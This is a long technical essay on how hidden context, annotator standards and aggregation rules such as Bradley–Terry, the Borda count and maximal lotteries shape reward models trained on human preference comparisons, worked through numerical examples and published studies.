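Suppose a user asks in a prompt how a common blood-pressure drug works. Response a explains it in plain words, and response b uses pharmacological terms. Patients prefer a with probability 0.9, and doctors prefer it with probability 0.2. If 70% of the annotators are patients and the rest are doctors, the share of labels that favor a is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.69. If only 30% are patients, it is 0.41.

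| | 70% patients | 30% patients |
|---|---|---|
| P(a ≻ b) | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Score gap in the Bradley–Terry model | 0.80 | −0.36 |
| Readers who get the answer they prefer if everyone gets the more popular one | 69% | 59% |
| Readers who get the answer they prefer if patients get a and doctors get b | 87% | 83% |

Each person's preference is the same in both columns, but the majority preference changes when patients make up about 43% of the annotators. A developer who recruits annotators through a patients' forum will therefore train a model to write plainly, while recruiting at a medical conference will lead to more technical writing.

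The example also shows how much disagreement a missing fact can cause. In the group with 70% patients, two annotators picked at random disagree 43% of the time. If 70% of the pairs were two patients and the other 30% were two doctors, they would disagree 22% of the time. So about half of the disagreement comes from mixing patients and doctors. The rest comes from patients who like technical answers, doctors who like plain ones, and anyone who is undecided.

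As with the printer announcement, the annotators may only be imagining one reader or the other. The developer then doesn't know what share of them imagined a patient, and it may not match the share of patients among the model's future users.

Public rankings of models also depend on this kind of mixture. In *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) used about 140,000 comparisons from Arena in which each prompt carries tags such as code, mathematics or creative writing. They let each model's Bradley–Terry score vary with the tags. Among ten models, Grok-4 came last for complex coding prompts and first for creative ones, and both times its 95% interval contained only that rank. Qwen-Max came second for complex coding (with an interval from first to third) and ninth for creative prompts (from fourth to tenth). If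 Arena attracted more programmers, Grok-4 would probably fall in the overall ranking even if no user's preferences changed.

Many of the other differences were too uncertain to support a ranking. For prompts tagged only as specific, ChatGPT-4o ranked third, but its interval ran from second to ninth. The estimates for combined tags also assume that the effects of separate tags add up. For prompts tagged only as code, Grok-4 ranked fifth, not last. Both a researcher and a reward model can determine these tags from the prompt, but the medical prompt contains no such information about its reader.

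### Splitting the error in two

Pitis and colleagues propose a model of how context gets lost. A user comes with an intent i, and each response y has a value u(i, y) given that intent. If annotators knew the intent, the Bradley–Terry formula would apply to the difference in value:

P(a ≻ b | i) = σ(u(i, a) − u(i, b))

A user's prompt x expresses her intent only in part. An annotator infers from the prompt what the user probably wanted and judges the responses accordingly. Different intents can lead to the same prompt, so the prompt only makes some intents more likely than others.

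Let z be a piece of context, such as the fact that the user is a doctor, and let p(z) be its probability given the prompt. Write Δ_z for the true value gap between a and b in that context. Pitis and colleagues define the gap for the prompt alone as the average over contexts:

Δ = Σ p(z) Δ_z

A reward model has its own estimates of both quantities, p̂(z) and Δ̂_z, and combines them in the same way to get Δ̂. Its error is therefore

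Δ − Δ̂ = Σ p(z) Δ_z − Σ p̂(z) Δ̂_z

Subtracting Σ p(z) Δ̂_z and adding it back leaves the total unchanged but lets us group the terms:

Δ − Δ̂ = Σ p(z) (Δ_z − Δ̂_z) + Σ (p(z) − p̂(z)) Δ̂_z

A sum can't be larger in size than the sizes of its parts added together, so

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ p(z) |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ |p(z) − p̂(z)| |Δ̂_z|

The first sum is the error that would remain if the model were given the context. The second is the error from getting the context wrong, and it grows with the estimated gap between the responses.

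In the medical example, the true gaps are 2.20 for patients and −1.39 for doctors, so with 70% patients the average is 1.12. Suppose a reward model estimates the gaps as 2.00 and −1.00 and weights patients and doctors equally. Its average is 0.50, which is too low by 0.62. The bound is 0.85, with 0.25 from the errors in the gaps and 0.60 from the wrong share of patients. The actual error is smaller because the errors in the two gaps partly cancel out. If the model applies its patient estimate to a doctor, its error is 3.39, of which 3.00 comes from misclassifying the user.

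The bound follows from arithmetic alone and holds however we divide up the contexts, so it can't show that dividing them up is worthwhile. That depends on whether inferring the context, or asking about it, is easier than learning preferences without it. Pitis and colleagues conjecture that it is easier, because a prompt probably has fewer relevant contexts than possible responses.

Their model also keeps much of the random-utility view, since it gives each response a fixed value for each intent. Averaging the value gaps gives a different result from counting labels, because the average gap of 1.12 corresponds to a probability of 0.75, while 69% of the labels favour a. Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that standard RLHF doesn't estimate this average.

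### A dataset in which every preference reverses

Telling a reward model about the context helps only if the model uses the information. To test whether models do, Pitis and colleagues built a dataset of over 20,000 examples generated by GPT-4 Turbo. Each example has a prompt, a context and two responses, one of which is better in that context. Each also has a partner with the same prompt and responses but a different context, in which the other response is better. A model that ignores the context can therefore do no better than chance.

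One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers nutrition and history, and the other covers the economics of the pizza trade. The context is either a short criterion ("Considers the economic impact of pineapple on pizza on the food industry") or a scenario, here a student preparing for a business competition.

| Model | No context | Criterion | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
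| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 90% | 75% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70 billion parameters) | 52% | 93% | 81% |
| Mistral reward model (7 billion) | 51% | 87% | 75% |
| The same reward model after training on such examples | 51% | 99% | 96% |

So a small model can learn to use context that the larger ones only partly used. The training also raised the Mistral model's accuracy from 68% to 79% on another synthetic dataset, in which the context is an instruction to the model about how to respond. GPT-4 Turbo scored 64% on that dataset.

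The results were less encouraging in a harsher test, where Pitis and colleagues took real comparisons from Arena and added a note saying that the user wanted examples of bad responses. A model that followed the note should have disagreed with the original users most of the time. UltraRM, a reward model with 13 billion parameters, still agreed with them in 72% of cases, the newly trained model in 52%, and GPT-4 Turbo in 39%. A developer therefore can't assume that a reward model has taken a fact into account just because the fact is in its input.

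The dataset can't show how often context reverses people's preferences, because every pair in it reverses by design. It also doesn't show what real students want from an essay about pizza. People who checked 100 examples of each version agreed with 97% of the criteria labels and 95% of the scenario labels, but this confirms only that the labels make sense given the context. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the examples using a procedure that aimed for agreement, and Pitis and colleagues accept that this made them rather easy. They also note that the examples are mostly in English, cover only single exchanges and may not match the preferences of all users.

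### Telling human judges about the user

Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, gave extra context to human judges as well as AI ones. They began with 3,580 prompts from five datasets used to compare models. GPT-4o classed 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as incomplete, and could put a prompt in more than one class. An open-ended prompt can still have a best answer that doesn't depend on the user. For example, a request to summarise recent research on mRNA counts as open-ended, but most readers might agree on which of two summaries is better. Three AI models agreed that 1,881 of the prompts, just over half, needed more context.

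The researchers supplied context as follow-up questions with answers, about nine per prompt. If a user asks whether coffee is good for her, one follow-up question is whether she has hypertension, and the answer might be yes. AI models wrote the questions, and people who checked a sample judged about 76% of those they checked to be important.

Human judges then compared three pairs of models under three conditions. In the first, neither the models nor the judges had any context. In the second, only the judges had the follow-up answers. In the third, both had them. Each condition covered 100 prompts per pair of models, with three judges for each prompt. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each model won by majority vote. The rest were ties.

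| Models | No context | Judges only | Models and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o against Gemini 1.5 Flash | 40–49 | 41–51 | 53–33 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet against Llama 3.1 405B | 59–38 | 46–36 | 56–24 |
| Gemma 2 27B against Jamba 1.5 Large | 39–54 | 37–50 | 49–34 |

The "judges only" condition matters most for estimating P(a ≻ b | x), because it gives the context to the judges but not to the models. In that condition, each of the three comparisons had the same winner as without context. When the models had the context too, the winner changed in two of the three. Those changes are evidence that some models tailor responses better than others, not that people change their minds about the same response when they learn who it is for.

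Neither result is precise. Between 80 and 93 prompts produced a majority in each cell, so each lead has a margin of error of about 20 points. The totals could also hide reversals on individual prompts. If knowing about the user moved ten verdicts towards GPT-4o and ten others towards Gemini, the score would stay the same.

Agreement among the judges rose only a little with context. Malaviya and colleagues measured agreement as the share of the three judges who sided with the majority. Across the three comparisons, it averaged 69% without context, 73% when only the judges had the context, and 75% when the models had it too. Three people choosing at random between the two responses and a tie would average 63%. Only one of the six increases was statistically significant, the one for Claude and Llama when both the models and the judges had the context. Going by the averages, telling the judges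 about the user removed about 13% of their disagreement, far less than the half removed in the medical example.

Some of that 13% may come from the judging procedure rather than the context. Judges who had the follow-up answers also had to check whether each response satisfied each answer before giving an overall verdict, while the other judges had no checklist. A list of criteria can make people agree more even if nothing in it is true of the user.

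Agreement was higher, at 77% to 83%, when one response satisfied more of the follow-up answers than the other. But Malaviya and colleagues don't report how often judges without context agreed on those prompts. The baseline they give matches the figures for their AI judges, not their human judges.

Context can also make people less likely to prefer either response. When the models had context, ties became more common in all three comparisons, rising from 4% of prompts to 20% for Claude and Llama. Malaviya and colleagues explain that people were less inclined to form a clear preference when both responses used the context well. If they are right, some of the preferences recorded without context were for whichever response happened to suit the user's situation.

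Malaviya and colleagues also studied which users a model's answers suit when the prompt doesn't describe the user. Gemini 1.5 Pro rated GPT-4o's default answers as better suited to people in Western countries, people with middle or high incomes, and young or middle-aged adults. Human ratings on a small sample correlated moderately with Gemini's for age (0.65) and culture (0.53) but only weakly for income (0.28), so the finding is tentative. It does suggest that answers to prompts without this context still suit some people better than others.

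### When the model remembers the user

If missing context were the main obstacle, people should prefer responses from a model that knows more about them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the October 2026 study in which ten people repeated their choices after three days, tested this. Its main experiment collected 821 judgements from 87 participants, who supplied a profile drawn from their ChatGPT history and a list of recent events. A language model then answered questions from that ChatGPT history twice, once with nine memories taken from the profile and list, and once with none. Because the questions were their own, participants didn't have to guess who was asking or why.

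The researchers varied how strongly they told the model to use what it knew.

| Instruction to the model | Preferred the response with memory | Preferred the one without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative: use memories only if they would meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Ordinary: use them where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Aggressive: use them whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

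The study gives no confidence intervals for these figures. If the judgements were divided evenly among the three instructions, each lead has a margin of error of about 11 points, and more if we account for each person having made several judgements. Only the result for the aggressive instruction is clearly different from an even split.

The outcome also depended on which model wrote the responses. Under ordinary instructions, participants preferred responses with memory to those without it by 44% to 35% for GPT-5.2 and 48% to 37% for Claude Opus 5, but they preferred responses without memory by 60% to 31% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A true and relevant fact about the user can still make a response worse if the model uses it badly.

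For each participant, an AI judge examined 100 candidate pairs and kept the 15 in which memory had made the largest substantive difference. The results therefore don't show how people would rate memory across everything they ask, where it may often change nothing. The selection could have pushed the results either way, since memory can make a large difference by being useful or by being intrusive. Participants also read in the instructions that the responses differed in how they used memory, which may have led some to look for it.

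Two examples suggest that memory helps when the prompt leaves out a fact that a definite answer needs. One participant asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting or over several evenings. The memories included a plan to watch a trilogy of Spider-Man films, so the response with memory could give a definite plan, while the other had to ask what "them" meant. The participant slightly preferred the response with memory. Another participant asked when to work on a presentation due the next day, a question that could get a sensible answer without the user's profile. The response with memory suggested noon because the profile described that as the user's most productive time, but the participant strongly preferred the other response. Neither participant explained the choice.

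AI judges chose responses with memory far more often than the participants did. Where participants had a strong preference, they chose the response with memory 45% of the time. GPT-5.2 chose it 67% of the time, and an existing reward model that could see the memories chose it 81% of the time. When the researchers hid the memories from the reward model, it chose that response only 20% of the time. Context also affected AI judges more than people in Malaviya and colleagues' experiment. When only the AI judges received the context, the winner changed in all three comparisons. A developer who adds context and then has an AI system judge the results may therefore overestimate how much users will like them.

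### What annotators think they are judging

An annotator also has to decide what "better" means. She may pick the response she would want, the one she thinks this user wants, or the one that best follows a rule. Unless the developer specifies the standard, it is another piece of hidden context.

Suppose 100 annotators compare the two answers about the blood-pressure drug. Forty would rather read the plain answer themselves, 80 think the user would want it, and 95 think it better follows a guideline that answers should make sense to readers without medical training. If each annotator picks one of these standards at random, the plain answer will get about 72% of the labels. This figure is a poor estimate of the annotators' own taste, of their beliefs about the user, and of how well the answers follow the guideline.

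Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, urge researchers to decide in advance whether annotators should report their own views or apply one view that the researchers have written down. The first approach, descriptive annotation, works like a survey, so disagreement may be what the researchers wanted to measure. In the second, prescriptive annotation, disagreement means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear. Röttger and colleagues warn that a dataset built without this decision neither captures the range of people's beliefs nor encodes a single belief consistently.

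They ran an experiment in which three groups of 20 annotators labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Agreement beyond chance (Fleiss' κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

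Asking annotators about criteria instead of their personal feelings made no visible difference when they had only a short definition. They seem to have kept applying their own views, since the first two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts their members disagreed about. A developer who asks for "the more helpful response" and defines helpfulness in a sentence may therefore be collecting judgments of personal taste. The experiment concerned single posts and a contested moral category, so detailed guidelines might produce a smaller gain when people compare two poems. Agreement of 93.7% shows that annotators applied the same standard, but it doesn't show that the standard was good.

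Developers have given annotators different tasks. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, quote Anthropic's account of an early dataset, for which it largely let crowd workers use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. They also report that agreement with OpenAI's own researchers was one of the company's four criteria for choosing annotators for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. Anthropic's method is close to descriptive annotation, while OpenAI's criterion lets its researchers' judgement shape the labels through the choice of annotators. Either approach may produce useful labels, but annotators chosen for agreeing with OpenAI's researchers are not a random sample of society. In the memory study, participants were told to judge purely by which response they would prefer to receive.

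Buyl and colleagues use "discretion" to mean annotators' freedom to decide what counts as better. To measure it, they took 21 principles from an earlier project, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty, and had GPT-4o judge which of two responses better followed each one. They defined a consensus as at least one principle favouring one response and none favouring the other. When there was a consensus, the human label went against it in 28.9% of cases in the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset.

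Buyl and colleagues call these labels arbitrary, which is too strong. The annotators never saw the 21 principles, so they can't have been disregarding them. A consensus may also mean only that GPT-4o judged one principle to favor a response and the other 20 to favor neither. GPT-4o went against the consensus less than 1% of the time when it chose between the responses in HH-RLHF, but Buyl and colleagues accept that this result is biased because GPT-4o had also judged the principles. The 28.9% is better read as how often annotators following their own intuitions disagreed with GPT-4o applying somebody else's rules.

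PKU-SafeRLHF contains separate labels for which response is better overall, more helpful and safer. Buyl and colleagues inferred a ranking of principles from each set of labels, using cases where the principles conflicted. The overall ranking ordered 26% of pairs of principles differently from the helpfulness ranking, and 32% differently from the safety ranking. The same responses can therefore yield different values depending on which of the three questions a developer treats as preference.

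The standard an annotator used is hard to recover afterwards. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators don't usually record which guideline they relied on for each label, and proposes that they report the relevant guidelines with the label. In a preference dataset, an annotator could note whether she judged for herself, for an imagined user or by a rule. This would take little effort and would let a developer fit a separate estimate for each standard, but it depends on annotators knowing which one they used.

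### How much context is enough

Adding context can always make labels easier to predict, because in the extreme case the context can include the answer. Pitis and colleagues imagine a context that states which response is preferred. A reward model given that context would make no errors, but working out the right context would be as hard as writing the best response.

One of their experiments comes close to this. GPT-4 wrote a plausible context for each of 1,000 real comparisons from Arena, based on the prompt and the two responses. These contexts raised the accuracy of their specially trained reward model only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 also saw which response the user had chosen, its contexts raised accuracy to 90.9%. Some of that gain may come from real facts about users that their choices revealed, but GPT-4 could produce the same gain by writing a description of the winning response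 instead of a context. The criterion about the economics of pineapple on pizza has a similar weakness, because only one of the two essays is about economics.

A developer can guard against this by fixing the context before seeing the choice, then checking whether it predicts choices on other prompts. Pitis and colleagues tried something similar with five invented user profiles. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the test set as each of these users would, and inferred each profile from labels on other prompts. Without a profile, the trained reward model matched 53% of the test labels. It matched 64% with a profile inferred from two choices, 76% with one inferred from 32, and 80% with the full profile. Because the inferred profiles improved predictions on new prompts, they must contain more than a record of which response won. However, GPT-4 Turbo supplied both the labels and the inferred profiles, and a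 real user's choices may follow her profile less closely.

Adding detail to the contexts also leaves fewer labels for each one. Nine follow-up questions with three possible answers each would produce 19,683 combinations. At about 320 labels per combination, precise estimates for a single pair of responses across all the combinations would take more than six million labels. The developer therefore has to pool labels across contexts as well as prompts, and assume that what she learns about one kind of user holds for similar users.

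She might stop when people given the same context disagree with each other no more often than one person disagrees with herself on another day. Lasting differences between people then explain little of the remaining disagreement. But an annotator may also disagree with herself because she imagines a patient one day and a doctor the next. That would lower the standard of consistency, so stopping there could be too soon.

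How much a prompt leaves open depends on the kind of facts it includes as well as the number. If it names the occasion for the goldfish poems, the choice between them still depends on the reader's taste. Adding that the reader loves rhyming couplets nearly settles the choice, but only by stating a preference. A developer personalising a model can use such a description, provided it also predicts the reader's choices between other poems. She has to leave it out if she wants to know whether annotators disagree about the poems or about the occasion.

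## What pooled comparisons reveal, and how the definition changes the trained model

If each annotator labels only one pair, pooled comparisons cannot distinguish a group with no preferences from one that is evenly divided. Suppose a large group of annotators compares three responses, a, b and c, and every pair splits in half, giving a probability of 0.5. The annotators may have no preferences and click at random, in which case any response would do. Or half the group may rank a above b above c, while the other half ranks them in reverse. Then b is everyone's second choice, and a model that always writes a gives half the group its least favourite response.

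A developer can tell the groups apart by asking each person for a little more.

| What the developer records | Nobody has a view | Two opposite rankings |
|---|---|---|
| One pair per person | Even split | Even split |
| Of those who pick a over b, the share who also pick b over c | 50% | 100% |
| Same answer when the same person sees the same pair again | 50% | 100% |
| Best of the three | A third each | Half pick a, half pick c, nobody picks b |
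| Full ranking of the three | All six orders, equally often | Two orders, equally often |

The second and third rows depend on knowing which labels came from the same person. Collecting many answers from each person doesn't provide this information unless the dataset links those answers to each other.

### What one label per person can identify

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) works out exactly how much single labels leave undetermined. Each person's tendency is the probability that she would pick a minus the probability that she would pick b. The average tendency across the population is the lead of a over b. The variance measures persistent disagreement, and is 0 if everyone has the same tendency and 1 if the population splits evenly into firm supporters of each response. The paper also defines a non-binary share, the probability that a person's honest answer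 is neither a nor b, for instance because she has no view or finds the two equal.

Single labels reveal the lead and nothing else. Write L for the lead, V for persistent disagreement and N for the non-binary share. If people with no answer to give toss a fair coin, every combination that satisfies these two conditions fits the data equally well:

N ≤ 1 − |L|

V ≤ 1 − N − L²

For the goldfish poems, where 70% of labels favour a, the lead is 0.4, so N can be anywhere from 0 to 0.6 and V from 0 to 0.84 − N. Three of the earlier populations fit: the 70 people who firmly prefer a and 30 who firmly prefer b (V = 0.84, N = 0), the group in which everyone picks a 70% of the time (V = 0, N = 0), and the 40 supporters of a alongside 60 people with no view (V = 0.24, N = 0.6).

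Asking the same people twice reveals V, because

(disagreement between two people) − (disagreement between one person's two answers) = V / 2

Two people picked at random disagree about the poems 42% of the time. If one person asked twice gives different answers 32% of the time, V is 0.20, far below its maximum of 0.84, so lasting differences in taste explain only a small part of the disagreement. But the developer can't tell from repeats whether the rest comes from noisy preferences or from people with no view, since both make answers vary in the same way. To tell them apart, the developer has to let people decline to choose. Saravanan and colleagues prove that repeats and an option to abstain together determine all three quantities, and that neither is enough alone.

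They connect this to three things a developer might do about disagreement: average it out as noise, personalise the model, or ask people for more information. In simulations where the single labels looked the same whichever action was right, a rule that used only those labels did little better than chance. Supplementing 512 single labels with at most 64 repeated pairs and 64 answers with an abstain option was enough to recover the right action reliably. By their bounds, guaranteeing the right action for one pair with 95% confidence in these simulations takes far more data, about 36,000 single labels, 9,000 repeated pairs and 570 answers with an abstain option. These are worst-case figures, but most pairs in a real dataset get only one label or a few.

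The data in these tests are synthetic, and the theory assumes that people keep the same tendency between their two answers. It is also generous to assume that people without a view choose either response with equal probability. If they favour one response, single labels are no longer enough to tell even which response more people prefer.

### Choosing from three

Best-of-three questions can reveal more without asking anyone twice. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, suppose that each response has a list of features, such as relevance and style, and that each person's score for it is a weighted sum of them. The aim is to recover how the weights vary across the population. If half the people have weights β and the other half have exactly opposite weights −β, a score gap of d for one half is −d for the other.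 The probability that a random person picks the first response is then

½σ(d) + ½σ(−d) = ½

This holds for every pair and every β, including β = 0, where all responses have the same score for everyone. So if each person labels only one pair, we can't determine β from the labels, however many people take part.

Suppose formality is the only feature, three responses have values of −1, 0 and 1, and the two weights are 2 and −2. If people choose the best of the three by Luce's rule, the middle response gets 1 / (1 + e² + e⁻²), or about 12% of the choices. If nobody cared about formality, it would get 33%. Chidambaram and colleagues restate a 2012 theorem from econometrics that one such choice per person is enough, under mild conditions, to recover the whole distribution of weights. The theorem requires an unlimited number of people and enough variety among the responses.

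Their impossibility proof applies when each person makes one comparison. Two comparisons from the same person would be enough to distinguish β and −β from zero, as in the table above, but recovering a more complicated distribution could take many more.

Best-of-three choices also solve a problem with Thurstone's complete law, which allows the noise on two responses to be correlated. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove that infinitely many combinations of values and correlations give the same probability for every pair, whereas best-of-three choices determine a single combination, up to changes of scale that don't affect anyone's choices. For example, if poem a, a copy of it with one comma moved, and an unrelated poem b are equally popular, people choose evenly within every pair, whether or not the noise on the two versions of a is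 correlated. When people choose among all three, b gets a third of the choices if the noise is independent, but about half if people in the mood for one version of a are also in the mood for the other.

Response times are another possible source of information, since people tend to take longer over close decisions. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) lists two 2026 papers that use response times to estimate preferences.

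All these results concern what drives people's choices, which may differ from what they prefer. If people with no view on which response is better tend to click on the longer one, a method that recovers everyone's weights will find a weight on length. The developer must still decide whether to count that weight as a preference.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Developers usually ignore these differences and fit one score per response. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows what those scores represent. It defines hidden context as anything that affects a label but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is, which question she was answering, what day it is, or a momentary error of judgement. The paper's main theorem applies whichever of these affects the labels.

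The theorem is that a Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their Borda count, which is a response's average probability of winning against the others. The proof is short. Write s_a for the score of response a, and p_ac for the share of labels that favour a over c. If annotators compare every pair equally often, raising or lowering s_a stops improving the fit when

Σ σ(s_a − s_c) = Σ p_ac

where both sums run over all the other responses c. In other words, the number of wins that the model predicts for a equals the number it actually gets. Now add ½ to both sides, as if a also competed with itself. The left-hand side becomes

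S(t) = Σ σ(t − s_c)

summed over all responses and evaluated at t = s_a. S is the same function for every response, and it increases with t. A response therefore has a higher score than another exactly when it has more wins. Adding a penalty on large scores, as the researchers do to make sure that a solution exists, adds another increasing term and leaves the argument intact.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent pairs, and a model that can give any score to any response. In practice, none of these conditions holds exactly. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model, also follows the Borda count.

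### Five people and three colours

An example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues shows how the Borda count can overrule a majority. Two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Red beats green for all five people and beats blue for two, so it has seven wins. Blue has six and green has two, so red comes first even though three of the five people prefer blue to both alternatives.

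The Bradley–Terry model gets there by misreporting the comparison that matters most.

| Comparison | Share who prefer the first colour | Probability in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Red over blue | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Blue over green | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Red over green | 1.00 | 0.82 |

No set of scores can reproduce all three shares. The closest fit predicts that red beats green less than unanimously and narrowly beats blue, although in the comparisons red beat green unanimously and lost to blue. A language model trained on these scores, with a penalty of τ = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, would answer red about 95% of the time.

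Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a small language model, the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, on labels from this population, and it learned to answer red almost every time. When they removed green, which was nobody's first choice, the same method produced a model that answered blue, even though nobody's ranking of red and blue had changed.

The result also depends on how often the developer shows each pair. If annotators compare red with blue twice as often as each of the other pairs, the fitted scores for red and blue are equal. If they compare them more often than that, blue has the highest score. Developers don't usually show all pairs equally often, so the order of the scores may partly reflect how they chose the pairs.

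Annotators who understand the method can exploit it. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that voters under the Borda count may gain by misreporting their preferences. If two of the three people who favour blue claim to prefer green to red, blue still has six wins but red drops to five, so blue comes first. These two people deliberately choose green over red even though they prefer red, which is a problem for any definition that equates preference with choice.

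### When people care by different amounts

A comparison records which response someone prefers but not how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, but the few who need the grant need to know about it.

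Suppose 80% of the users lose 1 unit of value from seeing the information and the other 20% gain 10. Showing it is then worth 1.2 units per user on average, but 80% of labels favor the response without it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. If the 20% gained only 2 units, showing it would lose 0.4 units per user on average, but the labels would be the same. So no method can work out the average value from comparisons alone, however many there are. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this in general. They also prove that Bradley–Terry scores rank responses by average value when hidden context adds independent random variation, with the same distribution for every response, around each average.

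The average may not be the right target, because a small group with extreme preferences could dominate it. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* argues that the average across user types is the best target for a single model, but acknowledges that the developer then needs more information about annotators. *The Sign Estimator* also finds that standard training can give weak or uncertain preferences too much influence and strong ones too little, and proposes a different way to combine them.

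Real data can contain the same problem. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, some labels mark the more helpful of two responses and others mark the more harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on both parts scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts, compared with 52% for the model trained only on helpfulness labels and 4% for the model trained only on harmlessness labels. However, the harmlessness model was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers to ordinary prompts.

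To address this, they estimate a range of values for each response instead of one score. A wide range suggests that hidden context matters, and a developer can then judge the response by the bottom of its range. With the better of two versions, judging responses this way cut the jailbreak rate to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. The method assumes that one response's value varies independently of another's. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues' theorem implies that pairwise labels can't confirm this assumption. A wide range might also come from conflicting instructions, opposed tastes or people with no view, and the range alone doesn't show which.

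### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Maura-Rivero and colleagues want to stop ranking responses by total wins. Let M(a, b) be the share of people who prefer a to b minus the share who prefer b to a. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities π, one for each response, such that for every response b

Σ π(a) M(a, b) ≥ 0

So if we draw a response from the lottery and compare it with any fixed rival, on average at least as many people prefer the drawn response as prefer the rival. In the colour example, M is 0.2 for blue against red and 0.2 for blue against green. The lottery therefore gives blue probability 1, as it would any option that beats every other by a majority.

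When majorities form a cycle, as they do for Ana, Bob and Carla, no colour beats both others. The maximal lottery gives each colour a probability of one third, so that each colour's win over one rival offsets its loss to the other.

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model towards such a lottery. Two copies of a model answer the same prompt, and training rewards each for giving an answer that people would prefer to the other's. At equilibrium, neither copy could raise its chance of being preferred by changing how often it gives each answer. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this equilibrium is a maximal lottery, provided that indifferent people split evenly between the two answers.

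They tested a related method, in which a model competes against itself, on the same colour datasets. The trained model answered blue almost every time for the group of five, with or without green among the options. For the cycle, it gave each colour about a third of the time, while the model from standard training always answered green, an arbitrary choice. These experiments used one prompt and invented people, so they show that the method works as the theory predicts, but not that real users would like the result.

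### When the mix of people shifts

Maximal lotteries have their own weakness. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines their use in comparing finished models, not in training. In its example, 80% of English speakers prefer model 1 to model 2, model 2 to model 3, and model 1 to model 3 in each respective comparison. Spanish speakers agree on the first two comparisons, but 80% of them prefer model 3 to model 1, so their majorities form a cycle.

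If 51% of the population speaks English, model 1 narrowly beats model 3 and the maximal lottery picks model 1 every time. If 49% does, model 3 narrowly beats model 1, and the lottery picks models 1 and 3 about 49.5% of the time each and model 2 about 1%. This shift of two percentage points roughly halves how often the lottery picks model 1, but Bradley–Terry scores would hardly move and would put model 1 first in both cases.

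Khalaf and colleagues propose robust lotteries, which maximise the worst result over a range of possible mixtures of groups. If the population could be anything from all English speakers to all Spanish speakers, the robust lottery in this example picks model 1 two-thirds of the time and model 2 one-third of the time. The lottery includes model 2 because it beats model 3, which Spanish speakers prefer to model 1. In each group, the lottery wins at least 40% of comparisons against any rival, whereas model 1 alone would win only 20% against model 3 among Spanish speakers.

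They also applied the method to votes from Arena, grouped by prompt language. The ordinary maximal lottery picked only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust lottery spread its probability over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. On held-out votes, robust lotteries raised the win rate in the worst-off groups and lowered it modestly in the best-off ones. This protection covers only the groups a developer has recorded, and prompt language was the only grouping in the data.

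### One hundred people and four estimates

The examples so far have mostly taken people's preferences as known. In the next one, the people and methods stay fixed, but the definition of a preference varies. Of 100 people, 30 firmly prefer response a and 30 firmly prefer response b. The other 40 have no view but pick a three times in four because it is longer. Response a also contains an error, and ten of its firm supporters would switch to b if they knew.

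If preferring a response means choosing it, a gets 30 labels from its supporters and 30 from people without a view, so the probability is 0.60. If only people with a view have a preference, it is 0.50. If preference means what those people would favour once they knew about the error, it falls to 20 out of 60, or 0.33.

Someone who thinks people have stable values could defend a fourth figure, 70%. On this view, a person who picks response a three times out of four values it more and sometimes chooses by mistake. If length is a legitimate part of what people value, 70 of the 100 people prefer response a.

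The table shows how each figure changes a language model that starts out equally likely to write either response. The fourth column gives the result of reward training with τ = 0.1, and the last gives the result of a maximal lottery.

| What counts as preferring a | P(a ≻ b) | Score gap | Reward training writes a | Maximal lottery writes a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuing it more, length included | 0.70 | 0.85 | More than 99.9% | 100% |
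| Choosing it | 0.60 | 0.41 | 98% | 100% |
| Choosing it and having a view | 0.50 | 0 | 50% | Any percentage |
| Favouring it once aware of the error, and having a view | 0.33 | −0.69 | 0.1% | 0% |

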